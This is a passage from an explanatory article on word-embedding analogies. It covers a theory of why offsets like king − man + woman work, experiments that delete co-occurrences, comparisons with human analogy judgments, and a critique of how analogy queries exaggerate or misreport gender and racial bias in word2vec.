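which is the vector for *queen*. Korchinski and colleagues prove that this works for any number of attributes and any strengths, as long as the counts contain no noise and the vectors have enough dimensions to hold all the attributes.

The toy case also shows why the number of dimensions matters. With only one number per word, the best choice is to encode royalty, because it has the larger effect. *King* and *queen* then share the value 0.77, and arithmetic cannot distinguish them until a second number encodes gender.

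It shows, too, why the logarithm helps. Without it, the factors stay multiplied:

(1 + s₁·g·g′) × (1 + s₂·r·r′) = 1 + s₁·g·g′ + s₂·r·r′ + s₁·s₂·(g·r)·(g′·r′)

Representing the last term takes an extra dimension that records the product g·r. That product is −1 for *king*, +1 for *man* and −1 for *woman*, so *king* − *man* + *woman* equals −3 in this dimension, while *queen* has +1. Vectors built from raw ratios therefore get worse at analogies once they have enough dimensions to include such products.

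### The model against Wikipedia

Korchinski and colleagues compared these predictions with co-occurrence counts from Wikipedia, using a vocabulary of 10,000 words and the Google questions. They built vectors directly from the table, adding one dimension at a time in order of importance, and accuracy rose as they did. Vectors from the logarithm of the ratios did better than vectors from the raw ratios, and their accuracy levelled off with many dimensions, as the model predicts.

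The main directions of the Wikipedia PMI table vary widely in strength. This is also evidence against an older theory by Sanjeev Arora and colleagues, which treats writing as a random walk through a space of meanings that looks the same in every direction. In such a space, the table's main directions would all be equally strong.

These results support the model only in broad terms. Korchinski and colleagues did not assign attributes to English words and test whether their effects multiply, and another theory might also predict that logarithms help.

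### Deleting every sentence with both king and queen

A more surprising prediction is that an embedding can relate *king* to *queen* even without sentences that mention both. Chiang, Camacho-Collados and Pardos (2020) had already tested this in *Understanding the Source of Semantic Regularities in Word Embeddings*. For one relation at a time, they deleted every sentence in a corpus of web text that contained both words of any pair in that relation, then trained word2vec on the remaining text.

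Deleting sentences also makes the words rarer, so in another version they added two new sentences for each deleted one, each containing one of the two words. In the harshest version they deleted every sentence with any two words from the relation's whole list, so that *king* no longer appeared with *man* or *woman* either. These are the percentages of correct answers:

| Relation | Full text | No pairs | No pairs, new sentences added | No two words from the list |
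|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family (*king*, *queen*) | 91.1 | 85.0 | 82.0 | 69.8 |
| Nationality (*Greece*, *Greek*) | 86.4 | 80.2 | 81.7 | 81.3 |
| Capitals of the world | 49.4 | 31.3 | 32.7 | 30.1 |
| Cities and US states | 14.1 | 7.7 | 7.7 | 8.6 |
| Average of six Google relations | 51.9 | 43.7 | 43.9 | 41.2 |
| Average of 20 BATS relations | 18.3 | 16.2 | 16.4 | 13.3 |

Direct co-occurrence clearly matters for capitals, where more than a third of the correct answers disappeared. For the Spanish counterpart of Canberra, *Barcelona* and *Valencia* ranked highest and *Madrid* ranked fifth. The vectors still placed the answer among Spanish cities, but had mostly lost the information about which one is the capital.

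For family words, most of the accuracy remained even after the most severe deletion. This is a problem for any account that relies on how often the paired words appear together. In *Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies* (2018), for example, Kawin Ethayarajh, David Duvenaud and Graeme Hirst tie an analogy to a version of PMI between the two words of each pair, which is undefined if the words never co-occur.

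The attribute model explains the result. With eight attributes there are 256 possible words, and each differs from exactly one other in gender alone. Deleting these pairs changes only one of the 256 entries in each row, and the rest still reflect gender. As the vocabulary grows, an attribute's effect on the table grows in proportion to the number of words, but the disturbance from deleting the pairs grows at most with the square root of that number. When Korchinski and colleagues deleted the pairs from their Wikipedia table, accuracy likewise fell only slightly, except at high dimensions, where noise dominated.

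The same redundancy appears with attributes that vary continuously. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) studied the months, whose vectors form a circle in calendar order. The circle remained after they removed all counts of months appearing near each other from a Wikipedia table of 25,000 words. *December* still co-occurs with *ski* and *August* with *beach*, so the season can be recovered from other words. A handful of seasonal words was enough to restore the order of the months, but the number words from *one* to *seventeen* did not help.

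### Attributes include stereotypes

In the attribute model, an attribute is anything that shifts a word's neighbours in a consistent way, whether or not it is part of the word's definition. If writers surround *nurse* with the words they also use when writing about women, the counts give it a feminine value, just as they do for *queen*. If *doctor* and *nurse* differed only in this respect, doctor − man + woman would land on *nurse* by the same arithmetic that leads from *king* to *queen*. Doctors and nurses differ in other ways, so the actual result also depends on those differences and on how one asks the question.

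Counting phrases would not reveal this stereotype. *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (Bolukbasi et al., 2016) points out that "male nurse" is several times more frequent in text than "female nurse", and that "female quarterback" is many times more frequent than "male quarterback". These counts would suggest that nurses are more typically male than quarterbacks are. The cause is reporting bias, writers' tendency to leave out what they expect readers to assume. People write "male nurse" because they expect readers to picture a nurse as a woman.

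Yet the vector for *nurse* lies closer to *female* than to *male*. The number of times *nurse* appears beside *male* is their direct co-occurrence, which is a single cell in the table. Cosine similarity between *nurse* and *female* compares their entire rows, so it measures how similar the words around them are. The column for *male* is only one of tens of thousands, and many others, presumably including *she* and *her*, make the row for *nurse* more similar to the row for *female*.

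Direct co-occurrence can still make words more similar. *Effects of High-Order Co-occurrences on Word Semantic Similarities* (2008) followed 28 word pairs while adding paragraphs one by one to a latent semantic analysis. Paragraphs containing both words raised their similarity by 0.73, compared with 0.11 for paragraphs that linked them only through shared neighbours. Latent semantic analysis counts words by paragraph, so two words in the same paragraph become more alike almost automatically. Even so, the French words for *flour* and *cake* grew more similar without appearing together.

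### What the model idealises

The attribute model assumes that every combination of attributes has a word. No language is like that, so Korchinski and colleagues tried a version with 12 attributes, kept a random 15 per cent of the 4,096 possible words and added noise to the counts. Analogies still worked very well, but the test does not cover the non-random gaps found in real vocabularies. The model also gives each word a single meaning, although words such as *bank* have several, and it leaves out attributes that apply only to some kinds of things, as breed applies to dogs.

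Real training does not reproduce the PMI table exactly either. To do so, word2vec would need far more dimensions than anyone uses. Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025) also stress in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models* that word2vec does not find the closest least-squares fit. PMI falls towards minus infinity for pairs that almost never co-occur, so a least-squares fit gives them too much weight. Karkada and colleagues analysed a simplified word2vec that replaces log x, where x is the ratio of actual to chance co-occurrence, with 2(x − 1)/(x + 1), and found that its vectors closely resemble those of word2vec.

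For a ratio of 1.5, the two formulas almost agree, at 0.41 and 0.40. For *cherry* and *pie*, which co-occur nearly 21 times as often as chance predicts, the logarithm is 3.04 but the replacement is only 1.82. The sum over attributes is therefore a good approximation only for weak associations.

Real offsets are also much less regular than the model's. In the toy case, the sum lands exactly on *queen*, with no need for an exclusion rule. Fournier and Dunbar cite earlier measurements in which two real offsets for the same relation are usually closer to perpendicular than to parallel, although they are better aligned than offsets between mismatched words. For some relations, such as opposites, the model gives no reason to expect a common offset. *Hot* and *cold* differ in temperature, while *before* and *after* differ in time, so "opposite" does not correspond to any one attribute. This fits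 Finley and colleagues' finding that the offset added nothing for opposites.

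## How word vectors differ from what people know about words

People easily see that *hot* is to *cold* as *before* is to *after*, although the offsets between such pairs don't share a direction. Because of gaps like this, some researchers say that word vectors hold associations rather than meanings. Comparing vectors with human judgments is one way to test this claim. Psychologists already had the parallelogram rule to test, which is forty years older than word2vec.

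### Thirty mammals in three dimensions

Rumelhart and Abrahamson (1973), in *A Model for Analogical Reasoning*, proposed that people solve analogies by moving through a mental space. They took their space from Nancy Henley, who had asked people to rate the difference between each pair of 30 common mammals on a scale from 0 to 10. A scaling program then placed the animals in three dimensions so that the distances matched the ratings as closely as possible. The dimensions correspond roughly to size, ferocity and resemblance to humans.

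For "rat is to pig as goat is to what?", the ideal answer lies at pig − rat + goat, just as in the offset method. There may be no animal at that point, so Rumelhart and Abrahamson assumed that the chance of choosing an option falls with its distance d from it:

chance of choosing option i = e^(−2.9·dᵢ) / (sum of e^(−2.9·d) over all options)

The figure 2.9, estimated from people's answers, implies that people choose an option about a quarter as often if it is half a unit further away, which is roughly the distance from *camel* to *antelope*.

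Thirty-five students ranked four options for each of 30 problems. About 71 per cent of first choices went to the option nearest the ideal point, and under 5 per cent went to the furthest. The correlation between the predicted and actual numbers of students choosing each option was 0.93.

This is strong support, but the test was easy. The space came from people's similarity ratings rather than from text, and the students chose from four options, spaced at increasing distances from the ideal point, rather than from a whole vocabulary.

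### The answers people give

Peterson, Chen and Griffiths (2020), in *Parallelograms revisited*, tested the rule on word2vec and GloVe. They collected about 30 answers to each of more than 800 analogy questions, covering relations such as part and whole, cause and effect, and opposites. On average, only about half of the people answering a question gave the most common answer.

Peterson and colleagues ranked every word in the vocabulary by its closeness to the point that the offset method predicts, and checked where people's answers fell. They also ranked the words only by similarity to the third word in the question, a rule Linzen called Only-b. This simpler rule did slightly better. When the two rules ranked an answer differently, Only-b placed it higher 54 per cent of the time with word2vec and 57 per cent with GloVe. The rules were about equally good for the most common answer to each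 question.

Liu, Marjieh and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy*, reanalysed the same answers with the same GloVe vectors. They found that the offset method's first response matched only 4.8 per cent of people's answers, which corrects the earlier paper's figure of around 80 per cent. About 78 per cent of the answers ranked in the top 0.1 per cent of the vocabulary, but that is still some 2,200 words.

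They also found that the offset method's poor average rank came mostly from a few of people's answers that it ranked very low, with 1 per cent of the answers accounting for half of the average. Among the 30 or so highest-ranked words, the offset method matched more of people's answers than similarity did.

They mainly argue that the parallelogram describes good analogies, even if people often produce worse ones. They collected answers to the same questions from six language models and asked people to rate these and the human answers. Raters tended to prefer the models' answers where these fitted the parallelogram better than the human answers did. Greater similarity to the third word did not raise the ratings and, if anything, lowered them. But fit was only weakly related to ratings. Across individual answers, the correlation was 0.19, so fit accounted for less than 4 per cent of the variation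 in ratings.

### Which relations match

People who are rushed or confused may fall back on similarity, so Peterson and colleagues also asked about relations directly. Participants saw two word pairs, such as *kitten* and *cat* next to *chick* and *chicken*, and rated the similarity of the two relationships from 1 to 7. Most of the 6,200 comparisons were between pairs with the same relation. The researchers compared the average ratings with how similar the offsets were, measured by cosine, which depends only on direction, and by distance, which also depends on length.

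The results varied widely between relations. Cosine worked best for people and their tools (*farmer* and *tractor*), and distance worked very well for places and their contents (*arsenal* and *weapon*). Cosine failed completely on synonyms (*car* and *auto*), opposites (*old* and *young*) and things paired with a quality they lack (*harmony* and *discordant*). Distance did better on opposites and missing qualities, but still worse than on most other relations. Differences in agreement among raters did not explain this pattern.

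Synonyms show why one measure is unlikely to work for every relation between words. The pair *car* and *auto* resembles the pair *buy* and *purchase* because the offset between the two words in each pair is short, whatever its direction.

### Judgments that break the rules of geometry

Better vectors might fix the match for a particular relation, so Peterson and colleagues also looked for human judgments that no fixed set of offsets could reproduce. They followed the psychologist Amos Tversky, who had shown in 1977 that people judge North Korea to be more similar to China than China is to North Korea. Distance and cosine cannot reproduce this difference because they are the same in both directions.

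In their experiment, about 1,000 people saw one word pair, thought about its relationship, and then rated how similar the relationship in another pair was. Different people saw the pairs in different orders. Out of 500 comparisons, 75 had significantly different ratings in the two orders, while chance would produce about 25. These are some of the examples:

| First pair | Second pair | Rating | Rating in reverse order |
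|---|---|---|---|
| angry, smile | exhausted, run | 4.76 | 2.36 |
| hairdresser, comb | pitcher, baseball | 6.10 | 4.84 |
| narrative, epilogue | animal, pig | 2.80 | 3.84 |

Someone who starts with *angry* and *smile* may think that angry people don't want to smile, and then notice that exhausted people don't want to run. If they start with *exhausted* and *run* instead, they may think that running makes people exhausted, a relation that doesn't carry over because smiling does not make people angry.

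Distances also obey the triangle inequality, so if x is close to y and y is close to z, x cannot be very far from z. Peterson and colleagues wrote twelve sets of three word pairs that they expected to violate it. In one set, people gave "nurse is to patient as mother is to baby" an average of 5.55 out of 7 and "mother is to baby as frog is to tadpole" 6.35, but they gave "nurse is to patient as frog is to tadpole" only 2.45.

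To test such cases, they rescaled the ratings to run from 0 to 1 and assumed that similarity falls exponentially with distance, as the psychologist Roger Shepard had proposed. Adding distances then corresponds to multiplying similarities, so the lowest of the three similarities should be at least the product of the other two. Here the product is 0.76 × 0.89 = 0.68, but the lowest similarity is 0.24. Nine of the twelve sets violated the inequality by a statistically significant margin. Since the researchers chose the sets for this purpose, the result shows that violations exist but not how common they are.

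In both experiments, a word pair has several relationships, and the other pair affects which one people notice. *Mother* and *baby* can be read as a carer and the person cared for, or as an adult and its young. The offset between their vectors is fixed, so it is the same for both readings. Peterson and colleagues leave open whether the parallelogram rule could work with vectors that depend on context.

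Larkey and Love (2003) describe another difficulty for spatial models. Cars and motorcycles differ in their number of wheels, a dimension they share. But cars also have seat belts, and motorcycles lack that dimension. A point in space has a value on every dimension, so it has no natural way to represent one that does not apply.

### Neighbours, opposites and double meanings

Lake and Murphy (2020) point out in *Word meaning in minds and machines* that an SUV is similar to a minivan but only associated with a wheel. Someone who confused *SUV* with *wheel* would not understand at least one of the words. Some of the evidence that word vectors hold only associations comes from an older method, latent semantic analysis, in which the nearest neighbours of *dog* include *barked*, *wagging*, *leash* and *kennel*, and *saddle* is closer to *horse* than *horses* is.

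Lake and Murphy then looked at word2vec-style vectors trained on 630 billion words. The nearest neighbours of *dog* were *dogs*, *puppy*, *pup*, *canine*, *pet*, *doggie*, *beagle*, *dachshund* and *cat*. These vectors represent similarity much better, though *saddle* is still closer to *horse* than *mule* is. The corpus also matters, since similar vectors trained on film subtitles gave a mixture of associated and similar words.

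Training on more text does not separate the vectors of opposites such as *hot* and *cold*, because both words fit naturally into sentences about soup, weather and water. *Computing Lexical Contrast* (2013) found that opposites appear in more similar contexts than random pairs do, and even more similar contexts than synonyms do. *Antonym-Synonym Classification Based on New Sub-space Embeddings* (2019) reports that the nearest GloVe neighbours of *small* include *large* and *big* as well as *tiny* and *little*. A program that replaced words with their nearest neighbours could therefore reverse the meaning of a sentence.

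Researchers have tried to fix this by adding information from outside the text. One method, counter-fitting, adjusts trained vectors to move synonyms closer together and opposites farther apart. But *A Hybrid Protocol for Large-Scale Semantic Dataset Generation in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) notes that counter-fitting needs an existing list of synonyms and opposites.

However, a high cosine between opposites does not prove that their difference is missing. *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (2026) found that similarity between language models' final embeddings was misleading about opposites, but a simple classifier could identify opposites from the models' internal activations.

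A fixed vector represents a word the same way in every sentence, so no new way of reading it can fully solve the problem of words with several meanings. *Bank*, for example, has one vector for both river banks and financial banks. Lake and Murphy compared this with BERT, a 2018 language model that computes contextual embeddings, which vary with the surrounding words. In "She swims toward the bank", BERT's vector for *bank* had a cosine of 0.74 with *shore* and 0.51 with *ATM*. In a sentence about depositing something at the bank, the cosines were 0.51 with *shore* and 0.66 with *ATM*. They caution that moving a vector towards the right meaning is easier than representing that meaning in detail, including facts such as that the metal *lead* is heavy and poisonous.

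### Reading size and danger off the vectors

Reporting bias, the habit of leaving out the obvious, also affects how often text mentions physical properties. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, give the example that almost all dogs have four legs, but few writers mention it. Several studies have found that word vectors capture detailed perceptual properties less well than facts about what things are or what they are for.

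*Semantic projection recovers rich human knowledge of multiple object features* (Grand, Blank and colleagues, 2022) showed that vectors nevertheless contain more of this knowledge than cosine similarity reveals. Dolphins and alligators are similar in size but not in how dangerous they are, and a single cosine cannot express both facts. Semantic projection measures one feature at a time. For size, it subtracts each of the vectors for *small*, *little* and *tiny* from each of those for *large*, *big* and *huge*, then averages the nine differences to get a direction from small to large. The dot product of this direction with the vector for *horse* is the horse's estimated size.

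In its 2018 preprint, *Semantic projection* tested 52 combinations of a category and a feature, such as animals by size or sports by danger, using GloVe vectors. For each combination, 25 people rated the items on a sliding scale. The median correlation between the projections and the average ratings was 0.47. The projections put 65 per cent of item pairs in the same order as people did, compared with 50 per cent for guessing and 73 per cent for agreement among the raters.

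The correlations ranged from 0.94 for first names by gender to −0.15 for cities by cost. Danger and gender worked for every category they were tested on. Size worked for animals and mythological creatures, and intelligence worked only for some categories. Physical properties are therefore sometimes present in text, but it is hard to predict which ones the vectors will contain.

The method needs words for both ends of a scale. When Grand and colleagues projected words onto *large*, *big* and *huge* alone, the median correlation fell to 0.18, and when they used only the words for small, it fell to zero. The vectors for *large* and *small* are similar, and subtracting one from the other removes what they share. What remains is mostly related to size, but the nine differences between individual pairs of opposites are far from parallel. The angle between one difference and the average of the others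 is nearly 60 degrees on average.

The person using the method still has to know that it makes sense to compare animals by size, and which words mark the ends of the scale.

### The argument that form is not enough

These experiments cannot settle whether vectors hold meaning unless "meaning" is defined. Bender and Koller define it as the relation between a linguistic expression and what a speaker intends to communicate by it, which is usually about something outside language. They define understanding as working out the intention from the expression, and form as the observable part of language, such as marks on a page. They conclude that a system trained only on form cannot learn meaning, however much text it gets, because it never observes what speakers intend.

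They illustrate this with a thought experiment. Two English speakers are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns to predict the replies, although it has never seen anything the messages describe. It then cuts the cable and poses as one of the speakers. It can manage small talk, and if the other speaker describes a new coconut catapult, it can reply "Cool idea, great job!" But when that speaker is being chased by a bear and asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, the octopus cannot help, because it does not know what the words refer to.

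In another example, Bender and Koller imagine a model that has read all the correct Java code on GitHub but has never seen a program's inputs and outputs. They argue that it could not execute a program, because the code alone does not contain that information. Colleagues objected that real code includes unit tests, which specify the output a program should produce for a given input. Bender and Koller accept this but count unit tests as a partial connection to something beyond form.

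If meaning is a relation to things outside language, then almost by definition a word vector on its own does not contain it. Projecting the vectors for animal names onto a scale can order the animals by size, but it cannot pick out the elephant in a photograph. The scale represents size only because people know what *large* refers to.

The prediction about behaviour is less certain. When Bender and Koller gave the bear problem to GPT-2, a language model from 2019, it produced the reply "You're not going to get away with this!" Current language models produce sensible advice on much harder problems. But many of them are also trained on images, human feedback and the results of running code, so their success does not show what a model can learn from text alone.

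### What human word meaning has to support

Lake and Murphy use a broader definition, in which a word points to a person's concepts, and these connect it to perception, action and general knowledge. In one of their examples, Marjorie says she cannot come to a reception because of Fred, and explains that Fred is her dog. Her listener can work out that Fred needs feeding and letting outside, though she has mentioned neither. They list five things that a theory of human word meaning must explain:

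| What people do with words | Example |
|---|---|
| Describe what they perceive, and understand such descriptions | saying that a knife on the table is dirty |
| Choose words to suit their goals | asking for a knife to cut the butter |
| Respond to instructions | picking up the knife carefully |
| Combine words in new ways | understanding "apartment dog" |
| Change their beliefs because of what they hear | learning that dolphins are mammals |

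Fixed word vectors help most with combining words. Adding the vectors for *French* and *actress* gives a vector closest to the one for *Juliet Binoche*. But addition ignores word order, so *an angry dog bit a sleeping snake* gets the same vector as *a sleeping snake bit an angry dog*. The vectors also don't connect *knife* to the sight of a knife or to a wish to cut something.

Lake and Murphy require only that a model's representations could support seeing and acting if someone connected them to a camera or a robot. By this definition, word vectors contain part of the meaning of words: a good deal of the similarity between them and some features of objects.

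### Meaning as relations among words

Another tradition places meaning largely within language. The linguist Ferdinand de Saussure held that a word gets its value from its contrasts with other words in the same language. Firth's slogan that we know a word by the company it keeps belongs to the same tradition. The psychologist Thomas Landauer, who helped develop latent semantic analysis, argued that the method was a theory of semantics, and Sahlgren makes a similar claim about distributional vectors in general.

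This view is plausible for words such as *Tuesday*, since most of what people know about Tuesday is how it relates to other days and to what people do on them. Studies cited by Grand and colleagues also give it some support. In these studies, people born blind knew which colours are similar and how *look*, *see* and *glance* differ, which they could not have learned by sight. But people born blind have other senses and talk with other people, so the studies do not show that someone could learn a whole language from text.

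Supporters of this view often cite Ludwig Wittgenstein's idea that meaning is use. Bender and Koller reply that "use" here means what people do with language in the world, not how words are distributed in a corpus. Wittgenstein's idea therefore supports the case for word vectors only if patterns in text adequately record what people do with words.

If a word's meaning consists of its relations to other words, then word vectors hold meanings, and the associations are part of those meanings. But fixed vectors capture these relations incompletely. For example, *bank* has the same vector whether it refers to a financial institution or the side of a river.

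## Man is to doctor as woman is to nurse: how the query shapes the answer

Word vectors reflect which words people write near each other, so they should pick up stereotypes as well as relations like country to capital and singular to plural. The best-known evidence of these stereotypes is a handful of analogies, such as "man is to doctor as woman is to nurse". But the answers depend on how researchers set up the query as well as on the vectors, and small changes to it can turn *nurse* into *midwife*, *gynecologist* or *doctor*.

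### Searching for pairs

Bolukbasi and colleagues worked mainly with the word2vec vectors that Google had trained on news articles. Instead of asking about particular words, they had a program search for pairs x and y that complete the analogy "she is to x as he is to y". It scored each pair as follows:

score(x, y) = cos(she − he, x − y) if the distance between x and y is at most δ, and 0 otherwise

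The cosine is high when the step from y to x points in the same direction as the step from *he* to *she*. The threshold δ keeps x and y reasonably similar. Bolukbasi and colleagues set it to 1, which for vectors of length 1 means that the cosine between x and y is at least 0.5.

They had reasons for comparing directions and for setting a threshold. When they looked for word pairs whose difference matched *she* − *he* in both length and direction, they mostly found pairs that have little to do with gender, such as *seventh* and *sixth* or *east* and *west*. When they used direction without a threshold, *her* became the best partner for the vast majority of words.

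They started with the 50,000 most frequent of the 3 million entries and removed any that contained capital letters, digits or punctuation or had 20 or more characters, which left 26,377. The program listed the highest-scoring pairs, using each x only once. It could not list "she is to doctor as he is to doctor", because the difference between a word and itself is zero and has no direction.

### What the crowd workers thought

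Ten crowd workers in the United States judged each of the top 150 pairs. They said whether it made sense as an analogy and whether it reflected a gender stereotype. By Bolukbasi and colleagues' count, at least five workers found 72 of the pairs appropriate and at least five found 29 stereotyped. (The published votes suggest that 29 is the number with six or more votes, since another nine pairs have exactly five.) These are some of the votes:

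| She | He | Appropriate | Stereotyped |
|---|---|---|---|
| midwife | doctor | 1 | 10 |
| sewing | carpentry | 2 | 9 |
| registered nurse | physician | 1 | 9 |
| softball | baseball | 4 | 8 |
| hairdresser | barber | 6 | 5 |
| handbag | briefcase | 8 | 3 |
| wonderful | great | 0 | 1 |
| queen | king | 10 | 0 |

The votes on medical pairs are weaker evidence than they look, because the instructions gave "doctor : man :: nurse : woman" as an example of a stereotype. Nothing in the instructions prompted the votes on *sewing* and *carpentry*.

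The ratings show that many of the pairs match stereotypes people recognise. They are weaker evidence of how strong the bias is, because the program ranks pairs by how well they line up with *she* and *he*, and some pairs will always rank highest. The count is more useful for comparing two sets of vectors, and Bolukbasi and colleagues also used it to test their debiasing algorithm.

### Nurse, midwife, gynecologist or doctors

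Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2020), in *Fair Is Better than Sensational*, used the same formula to answer a single question, "man is to doctor as woman is to what?", and varied the two settings. The answers were:

| Threshold δ | 10,000 words | 50,000 words | 100,000 words | 500,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | doctors | doctors | gynecologist | gynecologist |
| 0.9 | nurse | nurse | gynecologist | gynecologist |
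| 1.0 | nurse | midwife | gynecologist | gynecologist |
| 1.1 | nurse | midwife | gynecologist | nurse midwife |
| 1.2 | woman | woman | gynecologist | nurse midwife |

Bolukbasi and colleagues' settings, a threshold of 1.0 and a vocabulary of 50,000 words, give *midwife*. *Gynecologist* is the 51,839th most frequent entry, so their vocabulary just excludes it. With 100,000 words, it is the answer at every threshold shown. The threshold matters more with the smaller vocabularies. At 0.8, the answer must have a cosine of at least 0.68 with *doctor*, and the best remaining word is the plural, *doctors*. At 1.2, the minimum cosine is only 0.28, and *woman* itself qualifies.

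There is no correct answer against which to tune these settings. Nearly all the answers are associated with women, whichever settings one picks. This would tend to happen even if *doctor* were perfectly neutral, because the formula selects a word that differs from *doctor* in the direction of *woman*.

The question is also ambiguous. The embedding may return *gynecologist* because the patients are women, so the answer is little evidence of who does the job. In an earlier version of the paper, Nissim and colleagues (2019) asked "man is to doctor as dog is to what?" and got *veterinarian*.

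### Where homemaker came from

The analogy in Bolukbasi and colleagues' title, "man is to computer programmer as woman is to homemaker", came from the ordinary offset method. Their pair generator could not have produced it because *computer programmer*, the 57,255th most frequent entry, was not in the generator's vocabulary.

Zhang, Sneyd and Stevenson (2020), in *Robustness and Reliability of Gender Bias Assessment in Word Embeddings*, argue that the analogy "man is to computer programmer as woman is to homemaker" has nothing to do with gender bias. *Man* and *woman* have a cosine similarity of 0.77, and each is the other's nearest neighbour. If the difference between their vectors is small enough, the program will return the nearest neighbour of *computer programmer*, as Linzen found with plurals. *Homemaker* and *computer programmer* have a cosine similarity of 0.50, while random pairs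 of words average 0.13, so Zhang and colleagues attribute the answer *homemaker* to its similarity to *computer programmer*. They suspect that this similarity is noise, since both entries are rare.

They support this with questions in which gender is irrelevant. "Man is to apple as woman is to what?" gives *apples*. They took 550 word pairs unrelated to gender from the Google analogy set and put the first word of each pair into the same question. The program returned the second word for 22 per cent of all the pairs and 76 per cent of the singular-plural pairs. An answer to a question about *man* and *woman* is therefore not necessarily about gender.

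However, the step from *man* to *woman* is long enough that it can still affect the result. Their vectors have length 1 and a cosine of 0.77, which puts them 0.68 apart, about half the distance between two typical random words. Similarity explains why *homemaker* was a candidate, but Zhang and colleagues do not show that it was the nearest one. *Homemaker* also lies further towards *she* than any other occupation in Bolukbasi and colleagues' list, which would have helped make it the answer. I think both similarity and gender probably contributed.

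### Allowing doctor as an answer

The exclusion rule prevents the offset method from returning *doctor* here, and Linzen had already found that question words nearly always win without the rule. Nissim and colleagues applied this to the famous biased analogies, using the offset method, Levy and Goldberg's multiplicative variant (3CosMul) and Bolukbasi and colleagues' formula. "Restricted" means the original code, and "unrestricted" means that question words and rarer words are allowed:

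| Question | Offset method and 3CosMul, restricted | Offset method and 3CosMul, unrestricted | Bolukbasi formula, restricted | Bolukbasi formula, unrestricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| man : doctor, woman : ? | gynecologist | doctor | midwife | gynecologist |
| he : doctor, she : ? | nurse | doctor | nurse | nurse |
| man : computer programmer, woman : ? | homemaker | computer programmer | none | schoolteacher |

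Even with the exclusion rule, the offset method returns *nurse* only when the query uses *he* and *she*, not when it uses *man* and *woman*. Without the rule, it returns "man is to doctor as woman is to doctor". Nissim and colleagues conclude that it is unfair to call vectors biased for not returning *doctor* when the code forbids it.

They are right about that, but the unrestricted *doctor* is not evidence that the vectors are unbiased either. The unrestricted offset method also returns *king* for "man is to king as woman is to what?", although *king* is not a gender-neutral word. When Nissim and colleagues lifted the rule, the method's accuracy on the Google set, with every relation weighted equally, fell from 71 to 21 per cent. For family terms such as *brother* and *sister*, where the right answer always differs in gender, an earlier version of their paper gives a fall from 85 to 33 per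 cent.

The offset method scores each candidate by adding its similarity to *doctor* to its lean towards *woman*, which is its similarity to *woman* minus its similarity to *man*. *Doctor* is hard to outscore because its similarity to itself is 1. In the threshold table, *nurse* qualifies at a threshold of 0.9 but not at 0.8, which implies that its cosine with *doctor* is between about 0.60 and 0.68. To outscore *doctor*, *nurse* would therefore have to lean towards *woman* by at least 0.32 more than *doctor* does.

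That is a very large difference. Zhang and colleagues computed such leans for 48,088 common words, using ten pairs of gender words, and found a standard deviation of 0.053. By Church's figures, even *queen* leans towards *woman* by only 0.15. Even quite a strong stereotype could therefore be far too weak to displace *doctor*.

3CosMul depends less on the exclusion rule. Nissim and colleagues found that its accuracy, measured in the same way, fell only from 73 to 45 per cent. Its answer, *doctor*, is therefore slightly better evidence, but a method that gets more than half of ordinary questions wrong is still a poor test for bias.

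Software for measuring bias has the same problem. Responsibly's *Demo*, which documents one such toolkit, warns that the pair generator may introduce "fake" bias. The toolkit can check each pair by running the offset method in both directions without the exclusion rule. Of ten sample pairs, only *females* and *males* passed. The pair *female* and *male* failed because the program returned each word as its own counterpart. A check that rejects even this pair will also miss most stereotypes.

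It is more informative to ask the question both ways and compare several answers. Nissim and colleagues did this without the exclusion rule:

| Rank | man : doctor, woman : ? | woman : doctor, man : ? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | doctor | doctor |
| 2 | gynecologist | physician |
| 3 | nurse | doctors |
| 4 | doctors | surgeon |
| 5 | physician | dentist |
| 6 | pediatrician | cardiologist |
| 7 | nurse practitioner | neurologist |
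| 8 | obstetrician | neurosurgeon |
| 9 | ob-gyn | urologist |
| 10 | midwife | Doctor |

*Doctor* comes first in both lists, so the exclusion rule cannot explain the differences between them. Some answers, such as *obstetrician* and *urologist*, may reflect the patients' gender, but that does not explain why *nurse* is only in the first list and *surgeon* and *cardiologist* are only in the second. These lists are better evidence of a stereotype than the original analogy, though they cover only one occupation.

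### A query that ran backwards

Researchers who search many answers for a biased one can find it even when they asked the wrong question. *Black is to Criminal as Caucasian is to Police* (Manzini, Lim and colleagues, 2019) extended Bolukbasi and colleagues' work to race and religion, using word2vec vectors trained on about 56 million sentences from American Reddit users. Its first version illustrated racial bias with the analogy in the title.

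They meant to ask "black is to criminal as caucasian is to what?" but accidentally asked "caucasian is to criminal as black is to what?", as they later confirmed to Nissim and colleagues. The program computed *criminal* − *caucasian* + *black*, and *police* was among the top answers. They had therefore found "caucasian is to criminal as black is to police", the opposite of the stereotype they reported.

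They corrected the mistake in a second version, with new examples. Nissim and colleagues reran these examples on the same vectors without the exclusion rule and averaged the results over five training runs. In five of the six examples, a word from the query ranked above the reported answer. In three, the reported answer came from below the top result but within the top ten.

One example that held up was "jew is to journalist as muslim is to what?", for which *terrorist* had an average rank of 1.6, ahead of *journalist*. The offset method rarely ranks another word above the question word, so this is much stronger evidence of a stereotype than *nurse* is, at least for vectors trained on Reddit.

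A third version used different examples again, and Nissim and colleagues could not reasonably reproduce four of the six. In "christian is to familial as muslim is to warzone", *warzone* had an average rank of 7,172. Manzini and colleagues did not use analogies for their main measurements of bias, so these problems affect the illustrations more than the rest of the paper. But the illustrations spread the most widely, and the president of the Association for Computational Linguistics showed some of them in the opening speech of its 2019 conference.

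### Placing occupations on a line

Bolukbasi and colleagues also had a measure that avoids most of these problems. They projected occupation words onto the line from *he* to *she*. For vectors of length 1, the projection is proportional to

cos(occupation, she) − cos(occupation, he)

Every occupation gets a score, and a neutral one can score zero. The program does not have to choose an answer, so it needs no exclusion rule and nobody can pick a striking word from a list. Apart from words such as *businesswoman*, whose spelling suggests a gender, the occupations furthest towards *she* were *homemaker*, *nurse*, *receptionist*, *librarian* and *socialite*. Those furthest towards *he* were *maestro*, *skipper*, *protege*, *philosopher* and *captain*.

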